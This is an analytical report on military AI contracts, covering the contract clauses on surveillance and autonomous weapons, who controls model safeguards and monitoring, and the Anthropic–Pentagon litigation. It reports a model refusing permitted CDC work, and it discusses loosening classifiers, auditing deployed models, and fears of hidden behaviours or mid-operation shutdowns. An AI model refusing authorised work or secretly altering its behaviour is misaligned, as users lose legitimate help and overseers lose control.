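Suppose Pentagon analysts buy phone-location records from a data broker and ask a model to reconstruct the movements of everyone who attended a protest. Amodei used much the same example when he refused the Pentagon's terms. In his statement, reposted as *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he wrote that the government can now buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record means little alone, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, for millions of people. If Amodei is right about the law, a clause that allows any lawful use, with no other limits, permits the analysts' request. xAI's contract would permit it too, based on what is publicly known.

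Anthropic's exception would forbid tracking a whole crowd of Americans, since that is mass surveillance on any ordinary reading, but it probably wouldn't stop an analyst from looking up one suspect.

The surveillance terms in OpenAI's contract changed between February and March. The February version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities", meaning existing laws such as the Fourth Amendment. If those laws allow the government to buy the data, the analysts could have argued that this sentence allowed them to analyse it. The 2 March wording covers the protest case almost exactly, because it bars deliberate tracking of US persons, even when analysts do it by buying or using "commercially acquired" personal data.

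The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for data that analysts collect while looking for something else. In surveillance law, a "U.S. person" is roughly a citizen or permanent resident, so a foreign student living in Ohio might have no protection. The agreement also leaves out the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA. They would need a new agreement, which could have different terms.

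Still, OpenAI obtained a limit that appears to go further than the law, inside a contract that permits all lawful purposes. The Pentagon will evidently sometimes accept both terms together. It may not see the March wording as a concession, because OpenAI reports that the department already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. If so, the department loses nothing by putting the limit in writing, which makes its failure to agree with Anthropic harder to explain by the surveillance exception alone. In Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026), Anthropic says the last wording it received from the Pentagon "made virtually no progress" on either exception.

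Google's reported terms are weaker. Both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The condition about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, which would allow supervised mass surveillance. The contract also reportedly denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", so Google could object to analysis of the bought data but could not stop it. Axios reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

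### Choosing targets without human approval

In the second test, a model goes through drone footage, picks the vehicles to strike and sends their coordinates to armed drones, which attack without anyone confirming the choice.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Both kinds must undergo rigorous testing, and the people in charge must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever force is used.

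The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it does not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping the 2012 version's ambiguous phrase about human judgement. A weapon that chooses its own targets can therefore comply if it passes the tests and a senior official judges the level of human involvement appropriate.

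The Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes cyber operations and any autonomous system that is not itself a weapon. It may therefore not cover a language model that only ranks targets for a planning staff.

Anthropic's exception forbids the drone case. It covers only fully autonomous weapons, so the use would be permitted if a person approved each strike.

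OpenAI's public position is worded just as firmly, and one of its red lines is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract is narrower. It bars the model from independently directing such weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The directive requires an appropriate level of human judgement but arguably never requires human control over each choice of target, in which case this clause forbids very little.

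OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, and it argues in response that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself. That is true of a drone that has to work without a radio link, but in the case above the model can run in a data centre and transmit coordinates.

OpenAI also says its contract locks in today's laws and policies, so later changes cannot loosen it. The published text supports this for the testing requirement, where it cites the directive by date. The sentence on human control has no date, so a Pentagon lawyer could easily read it as referring to whatever policy is in force at the time. The difference could soon matter, because NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

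Google's reported wording includes "target selection", so it fits the drone case better than OpenAI's. But Google has given up the right to insist on that wording. For xAI, the answer again depends on what the law and the directive allow at the time.

### The Pentagon's argument

The administration starts from the premise, which few people would dispute, that decisions about military force belong to the elected government. The White House memorandum describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with the democratic process and ends with the people who carry out a mission. If a company can forbid a lawful strike, its executives become part of that chain without being elected or appointed to it.

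The premise covers what the government may do, though, not what a company must help it do. A firm that refuses to make landmines still leaves the government in command of the army. Congress is also part of the elected government, and it did not vote for the lawful-use clause, which Hegseth introduced by memo. The premise does support a government decision to buy only from suppliers who accept the clause.

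The next premise is that suppliers lack the information to judge, because a developer does not see the intelligence behind an operation or know what the enemy is about to do. When dozens of missiles are attacking a ship, there may be no time for a person to approve each interception, and a rule requiring that approval, written by an AI company months earlier, could get the crew killed.

This is a good argument against letting a developer rule on individual operations, but a weaker one against limits on a whole category of use that rest on facts about the model, which the developer knows better. The Pentagon acknowledged this in its 2025 contracts when it asked the developers to forecast the dangers of future models. Those contracts also let the Pentagon brief the companies on missions and threats, so it can narrow their information gap when it wants to.

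The last premise is that a private veto is unaccountable, because voters cannot remove a chief executive. A supplier that changes its mind during a war could also leave soldiers without a tool they rely on, so NSPM-11 calls for a supply chain that "cannot be severed in times of conflict".

But Anthropic's exceptions were agreed terms, which differ from a veto. The government knows about a term when it signs and can plan around it or buy elsewhere, whereas a veto lets the supplier intervene in an operation already under way. The Pentagon can fairly reply that once a developer builds a term into the model, a refusal in the middle of a task feels much like a veto to the user.

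The Pentagon also has eight willing suppliers, so no single refusal can block a lawful operation. "Overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing," Stanley told CNBC. But if every contract contained the same binding limits, the companies together would have the veto that the Pentagon fears. Google's spokesperson spoke of a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and unsupervised autonomous weapons, and OpenAI says that several other developers generally share its red lines.

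Accountability is also weak on the government's side. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting civil liberties, but EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, dismisses such assurances as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Voters can hardly hold officials to contract terms that only the government and the supplier have read.

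### The case for supplier limits

Amodei does not object to military work as such. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he stressed that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. He defended the two exceptions on narrower grounds.

Amodei argued that surveillance law lags behind what AI can do, because legislators who left data purchases unregulated did not anticipate a machine that could read all of the data at once. The obvious objection is that the gap in the law may be deliberate. Members of both parties have opposed these purchases, as Amodei noted, so Congress knows about the practice and has not stopped it. A company that fills the gap substitutes its own judgement for the legislature's. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei answered that Congress should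 set the limits itself. That makes the supplier's limit a stopgap, which is easier to defend than a permanent private rule.

He argued that frontier models are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Vincent cites research in which models acting as military decision-makers tended to escalate quickly under time pressure. The Pentagon could reply that its own testers can try a system in realistic conditions, which no AI company can do. The administration's budget request this year weakens that reply, because it would cut the funding of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

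The reliability argument weakens as models improve, and they have improved a great deal even since February 2026. A developer that bases a limit on unreliability should be able to say what test result would lead it to lift the limit. If it cannot, the Pentagon has some reason to suspect that the developer's real objection is moral.

The simplest argument for supplier limits is that a company may decline to sell. The government may likewise decline to buy, and the termination rule in NSPM-11 is mostly an exercise of that freedom. The argument therefore justifies only a refusal to deal, by either side, and doesn't entitle Anthropic to a contract on its own terms. It also doesn't by itself establish whether the government may penalise the company as well, a question the courts have had to consider.

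The Pentagon's case is strongest when it denies suppliers any say over a particular operation. Developers have the best case for setting a limit when the law doesn't address an issue and the limit is specific enough for both sides to know in advance what it covers. OpenAI's March wording on purchased data sets such a limit, but its wording on autonomous weapons does not, because it refers to policies that the Pentagon can rewrite.

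### Bills that would put limits into law

A statute would bind every supplier at once, including those with secret contracts, because each new prohibition narrows what counts as lawful use. Congress has mostly worked through the annual defence authorisation act. LawAI notes that the act for fiscal year 2026 already contains a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft for 2027, which it approved on 10 June. According to Liang, the draft would require military AI to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or shut it down, and keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses in a central repository. The draft would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

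Much of this came from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the language that Senator Mark Kelly contributed on human responsibility for lethal force. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems, so the committee wants the military to have the technology it was regulating.

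The House bill, summarised in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, takes a lighter approach. It directs the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 and to set requirements for testing, human involvement and audits, but largely lets the department decide what those requirements are.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee. A newer text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December and provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually means that negotiators from the two chambers have reached a deal. Both chambers still had to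 vote on it at that point, and the Senate committee's rules will become law only if the final act keeps them.

Several other bills have been introduced but have not become law. One from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, while the Senate committee's draft has no such ban. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin have their own proposals. In October Gillibrand and the Republican Jim Banks proposed that large AI contractors report security incidents and troubling model behaviour to the Pentagon, but Vincent, in describing the bill, mentions no new limits on how the military may use a model. Outside Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, to give human operators at least a few seconds to think before approving a strike.

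Even the Senate committee's draft would not settle either test case. It requires that people be able to supervise a weapon and intervene, but not that they approve each target, so the drones could still attack vehicles the model had picked. Liang found the draft less specific on domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills. A developer that objects to either use would still have to write the limit into its own contract.

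## Who controls the safeguards once a model is in military use

In 2025 Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, which was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, recounts a government lawyer's complaint that a guardrail had blocked work the agency was allowed to do. The Pentagon's contract, by contrast, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the prohibition and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

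Permission is what the contract allows the customer to do, and control is the power to decide how the model behaves when the customer tries to do it. The CDC had permission but little control. The Pentagon had a good deal of control over its model's behavior, although its contract allowed only limited use.

### From training to shutdown

The developer alone sets the first safeguards, when it trains the model. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's opinion in the dispute, describes how Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written set of principles that the company calls a constitution. These behaviors are part of the model's weights, so they go wherever the model goes, and a customer who cannot retrain the model cannot reliably remove them. Nobody can inspect them directly,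 so even the developer learns what a model will refuse mostly by testing its responses to prompts.

A developer can change what a model refuses by training a separate version for governments. Anthropic built Claude Gov, a family of such models that the Pentagon began using in March 2025, to refuse less often when users give it classified material. For example, an intelligence analyst may need a summary of a foreign missile design, a request that would look alarming from a member of the public.

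Classifiers are separate programs that check users' prompts and the model's answers, and can block either. Whoever runs them can adjust them without retraining the model, so they are much easier to loosen than trained refusals. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. The equivalent on Claude Gov cannot block anything. It only records risk scores for prompts, and Anthropic cannot see those scores.

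Who hosts a model largely determines who can operate its other safeguards. On Pentagon systems, Anthropic only handed over the model, either to the department or to a main contractor. It could not read the prompts, so only the Pentagon and its contractors could monitor what people did with Claude.

Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so to update it, the company has to train a new model. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test that model before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. It therefore decides what a new version is like, but the Pentagon can decline to install it.

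Whoever runs the machines also controls whether a model is shut down. A developer in Anthropic's position can end the contract or withhold the next version, but the installed copy keeps working.

### Three ways of dividing control

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Anthropic trains a version that refuses less | OpenAI says it supplies no "guardrails off" models | Not public |
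| Classifiers | A monitor that cannot block anything | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google adjusts them when the government asks |
| Who sees the use | The Pentagon and its contractors | Also cleared OpenAI staff, to an unstated extent | Not public |
| Basis for this account | Court record | The company's own statement | Press reports |

OpenAI claims the most control. In a statement on 28 February 2026, it said it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, its name for the protections around the model. It provides the model only through the cloud and has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances working on the deployment. It said this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

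A classifier can verify only so much, because it has to infer a request's purpose from the text. Suppose an officer asks the model to rank twenty vehicles by how likely they are to be carrying missiles. The request looks the same whether another officer will review the list or a program will pass the top entry to a drone. Cleared staff could find out by asking, but OpenAI hasn't said how much of the traffic they may read or what happens if the Pentagon disagrees with them. The only remedy it mentions for a breach is ending the contract.

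The timing of the deal is also odd. The Pentagon argued against Anthropic in a memo on 2 March that a supplier might alter or disable a model during an operation. Three days earlier, it had reached an agreement with OpenAI, which says it runs and updates the filters on a live system. Perhaps officials trusted OpenAI more, or "full discretion" means less in the contract than in OpenAI's public statement. President Trump's June memorandum makes OpenAI's claim to full discretion even harder to sustain, because it bars suppliers from blocking a system, and a classifier that stops a lawful request would seem to do that. OpenAI's statement predates the memorandum and may no longer describe the arrangement.

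Axios, citing The Information, reported that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Bullock saw no such term in the published parts of OpenAI's contract, but cautioned that other parts might undermine OpenAI's assurances.

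Under this term, Google's engineers would still adjust the safeguards themselves, so the company would know which ones it had loosened, but it could not refuse. The scope of this duty depends on wording that nobody has published. If it covers only the filters around the model, Gemini would keep the refusals it learned in training. Bullock reads the term as also covering safeguards inside the model, which might oblige Google to retrain it.

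The Pentagon has a decent argument for such a term. Filters designed for the public sometimes block legitimate government work, as the CDC found, and a customer in the middle of an operation needs a supplier that is obliged to fix the problem. But a contract could require the supplier to correct false alarms while leaving the agreed prohibitions alone, and nothing in the reports suggests that Google's contract is limited in this way.

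OpenAI has criticised a third approach, in which developers reduce their guardrails and rely mainly on usage policies. This description fits Claude Gov's monitor better than its training. The D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had stopped government users more than once, although the one case the district court described, the CDC's, involved the commercial model. OpenAI is also not well placed to make this criticism, because Axios had reported two weeks before its statement, and before its classified deal, that OpenAI had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for its Pentagon work.

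With a government-specific model, the developer agrees before delivery which safeguards to relax. It can test that version carefully, and nobody has to negotiate over filters during an operation. After delivery, though, the developer can rely only on the contract and the refusals it trained into the model to limit how the model is used.

### Whether cloud hosting rules out autonomous weapons

Today's hardware lends some support to OpenAI's argument that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are too slow and too large to go inside something like a drone.

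But a strike involves several steps, and only the last ones happen on the weapon. A remote model can pick the targets, as in the earlier drone case, and if it can operate other software, it can also assign the weapons. The weapon itself may be simple, since it only has to reach a set of coordinates.

Whether that chain is autonomous depends on whether a person has to approve the target, not on where the computer is. The D.C. Circuit described a use in which Claude "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target" and then launches a strike. That description does not require the model to be on board.

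Human approval can also become a formality. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the five-second rule, warned in a paper quoted by Axios that an operator without time to think "can collapse into a rubber-stamping function". If a remote model proposes targets faster than people can check them, the military gets much of the effect of an autonomous weapon even though a person still approves each one.

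Cloud hosting does help OpenAI monitor how the military uses its model. Every request passes through servers where OpenAI says it runs classifiers, so the company might notice a steady flow of targeting requests. It would be much less likely to notice them if the model ran on a drone. This protection depends on how much access OpenAI has to the records and how free it is to act on them.

### Whether Anthropic could have switched Claude off

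Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the 2 March memo. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change the model's behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the Pentagon had crossed the company's red lines. He also warned of backdoors (hidden ways into a system). He repeated in a 17 March court declaration that Anthropic might shut off the Pentagon's use of Claude.

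Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, answered in a detailed declaration that a deployed model does not change on its own, and that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is on Pentagon systems. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. In his next declaration, a week after his first, Michael dropped the claim about interference during operations and discussed only new versions of the model. The government later told the district court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

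Some of the confusion seems to have come from mixing up permission and control. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line, and his memo described this as giving Anthropic an approval role in operations. Officers would reasonably hate such an arrangement. But the call would only have settled whether the Pentagon had permission. If the Pentagon had not called, the installed copy of Claude would have behaved exactly as before.

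In Parloff's account, the government's remaining argument was that a developer could train new guardrails into the next version of a model without disclosing them. Its lawyer contrasted a model with a rifle, which a buyer can take apart and inspect. Anthropic's lawyer replied that every frontier developer has the same privileged access to its models, and that a saboteur would have promised the Pentagon anything and kept quiet. The government had no evidence that the Pentagon's own tests would miss such a change, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model.

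The government is right that testing cannot prove a model safe. Testers try a limited set of prompts, so they could miss a behaviour that appears only in rare situations. This is a good reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly, including those of the eight companies now cleared for classified networks, but it gives little reason to single out Anthropic.

The appeals court gave the point more weight. Anthropic had denied having a kill switch, and Bot Mutiny quotes the court's reply that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The court is right, and a supplier's real power comes from its control over newer models. The Pentagon may be able to keep an old version of Claude running, but developers release better models every few months, so an old version soon becomes a handicap. Thayer defends the government by pointing to the "operational uncertainty"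 that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. That worry is justified if it is about future supply, but much less so if it is about a sudden shutdown.

The Pentagon could reduce this dependence by buying the right to modify models itself. According to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, the Pentagon needs AI systems it can modify and upgrade, but has had a conflicted strategy for acquiring the rights. Developers would probably resist selling this right, since a customer that can retrain a model can also train it to stop refusing requests.

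The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, the judges read "manipulate" in the supply-chain statute as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", which requires no bad motive. By that definition, a company that runs and updates classifiers on a live system manipulates its model more than Anthropic did.

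### What outsiders can check

Developers usually release a model with a system card, which reports how the model did in safety tests. The system card for commercial Claude is a poor guide to Claude Gov, which refuses different requests and has a weaker monitor and a different usage policy. The card also leaves out the most relevant tests, because a realistic test of secret military work would probably be secret too.

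The Pentagon and the cloud companies tested the military version of Claude. The Pentagon wants a model that does what it asks, and the cloud companies want to keep a large customer, so neither has much reason to look for uses that break the supplier's limits. OpenAI's safety researchers with security clearances might look, but they work for the company. Neither the district court's account of the testing nor OpenAI's statement mentions an independent evaluator with a clearance and access to a deployed system. The Google researcher who spoke to Nolan said colleagues feared dangerous uses of their work that they could not see or verify.

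A clearance would only make an auditor eligible to see secrets, and the Pentagon would still have to agree that the auditor needed to see these particular ones. Axios reported that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit advocacy group, wants better testing and verification before the military deploys a system. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to verify systems thoroughly before the Pentagon awards a contract. Checks at those stages would catch problems in the model, but not a filter that someone loosens six months later.

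An independent auditor with access to the running system could settle several factual questions fairly easily. The auditor could compare a digital fingerprint of the installed weights with that of the approved version to see whether anyone had swapped the model. Network settings and account records would show whether the supplier could reach the model from outside, which the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed for most of March. A log of changes to Google's filters would show how often the government had asked the company to loosen them. The auditor could also give the commercial and government versions of a model the same prompts, then publish the difference in refusal rates while keeping the prompts private.

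Checking how people use the model is harder. If the logs are complete and the auditor chooses the sample, a sample of prompts might reveal an analyst giving the model purchased location data on Americans. The same logs might not show whether a person approved a strike, since that decision could happen in another system whose records the auditor would also need. No audit could rule out a hidden behaviour that nobody has yet found a way to trigger. The public findings would have to be short, perhaps only a statement that the classifiers OpenAI described were running when the auditors checked.

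## Dependence on the state: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government had several ways to damage Anthropic, and it used most of them in early 2026 after the company refused to drop its two limits on military use. Anthropic, by contrast, had no way to switch off the Pentagon's copy of Claude. The lawsuits that followed put much of the dispute on the public record.

A company's dependence on a state is what it would lose if the state stopped buying from it or retaliated against it. Any customer can stop buying, but a state can retaliate with powers that ordinary customers don't have, such as ordering other agencies to drop the company, forbidding contractors to deal with it or threatening prosecution. A developer that earns very little from a defence ministry may therefore still lose a lot if the state retaliates.

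### The negotiations

The Pentagon had trusted Anthropic for some time. Its security agency cleared the company for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the department identified no supply-chain risk in the company before 2 March 2026.

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but refused to drop two. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. These concessions largely explain why the list of prohibitions it defended in February 2026 was much shorter than the one it had published in June 2024.

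From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Amodei and Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, exchanged emails and draft contract language. The correspondence was respectful, and the government later filed most of it in court. Besides his point about unreliable autonomous weapons, Amodei argued that Claude, if used for mass surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

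Besides its concerns about reliability, Anthropic argued that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and no test result could resolve that objection.

The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January added to the distrust. Bot Mutiny's account of the appeals court's opinion cites media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's role in the operation with Palantir, a defence software contractor. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to the use. Michael identified nothing that anyone at Anthropic had done to stop it. Officers might reasonably dislike a supplier asking questions about a raid, but such questions are weak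 evidence that the supplier plans to sabotage one.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that the department had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what is needed for national defence.

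Judge Rita Lin later noted that these threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as essential. But either would have affected the company beyond the loss of a customer.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

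Agencies that had no part in the contract talks acted within days. The General Services Administration and the government's personnel office suspended access to Claude. The Treasury stopped using Anthropic's products, and the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

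On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, let him exclude Anthropic from supplying national-security systems as a contractor or subcontractor. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of a 2018 law on the security of federal technology purchases, and he used it to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. The department then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

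The negotiations were still under way on 4 March, when Michael sent Amodei updated contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier, Michael had described Anthropic in a memo as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat. Also on 4 March, The Information revealed a message in which Amodei had told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal were "safety theater". The leak may have ended the talks, but the court record doesn't establish that.

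### The first court orders

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It filed its other claims in Judge Lin's court in California. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the two cases involve different statutes and are proceeding separately.

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the final judgment. It blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers. The government appealed without asking for an emergency suspension of the order. PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported that the administration removed its labels from the company and allowed federal employees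 and contractors to keep using Claude.

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to stay, or suspend, the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. It did not rule on whether the designation was lawful, and it agreed to hear the case quickly. But the order shows the risk for developers of relying on the courts for protection. The judges treated the harm as contained even though Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

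### Judge Lin's judgment of 27 August

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures without that speech.

On the first point, Lin relied on Hegseth's attacks on Anthropic's "arrogance" and rhetoric, and on Michael's claim in a memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was using the negotiations for public relations. On the second, she noted that the two limits had been in force for two years without the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

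Hegseth's ultimatum is the main difficulty for Lin's reading. He had said the designation would follow if Anthropic did not sign, which suggests that signing would have prevented it. Lin replied that, according to the government, the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract said. But the government's lawyers took that position months later, so it is poor evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February.

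The breadth of the punishment supports Lin better. If the administration had only wanted a supplier with different terms, it would not have needed to remove Claude from the Treasury or ban contractors from using it in unrelated work. Anthropic argued that the principles at stake affect every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes (Metz, 2026, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

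Lin also found that the government should have heard from Anthropic before designating it a security risk. The company learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, which the government had labelled a Chinese military company without first giving it a proper chance to respond.

The section 3252 designation also failed to meet the law's requirements. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, which Lin took to mean covert attacks, not an open argument about a contract. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he mentioned none in his letters to the committees. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating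 with Anthropic at the time. The government conceded that no statute authorised the boycott.

Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

On 25 September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the other designation. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its function. The majority read "manipulate" broadly enough that a company that trains restrictions into its models can pose such a risk even if its intentions are good.

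The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon's decision was amply supported by Claude's past refusals of government requests and by the dispute over the foreign operation, which had left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" mid-operation.

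Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". That is equally true of rivals' models, so Anthropic differed from them in insisting on two contract terms. A supplier that insists on limits may well be more likely to build them into its next model, which is probably the best argument for treating such a supplier differently.

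On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The ultimatum supports this finding.

The court's reasoning about notice is less convincing. It accepted that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly and could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. Yet the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which is a long time if the product posed an urgent danger. The majority added that any error was harmless, because Anthropic had since put its objections to Hegseth, who rejected them on 3 June. But Hegseth had announced in February that "This decision is final", so the later review was a poor substitute for a hearing before he decided.

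Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented. She interpreted "manipulate" from the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the statute to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

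The majority has a good textual point about who can pose a risk, since Congress wrote "any person" in this law and "an adversary" in the other. But those words don't settle what the person must do. On that question Henderson's reading seems better, because it would be odd for a law that lists sabotage and malicious code to also cover ordinary product design.

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different measures under different laws.

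| Measure | What it barred | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Any federal agency's use of Anthropic's technology | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's boycott | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic's products in national-security systems | Lin set it aside |
| Section 4713 designation | Claude in the Pentagon's supply chain, including through contractors | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

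According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. Lin had no power to review the section 4713 designation. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the department, but Anthropic can still sell to civilian agencies, and military contractors can use Claude in their other business.

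The findings about motive are harder to reconcile, because Michael's memo was the main justification for both designations. One court found that the government acted largely because of Anthropic's statements, while the other found that it acted because of the company's refusal to sign. Both can be partly right, since the refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but anger at the company's public stance better explains the measures that went beyond that.

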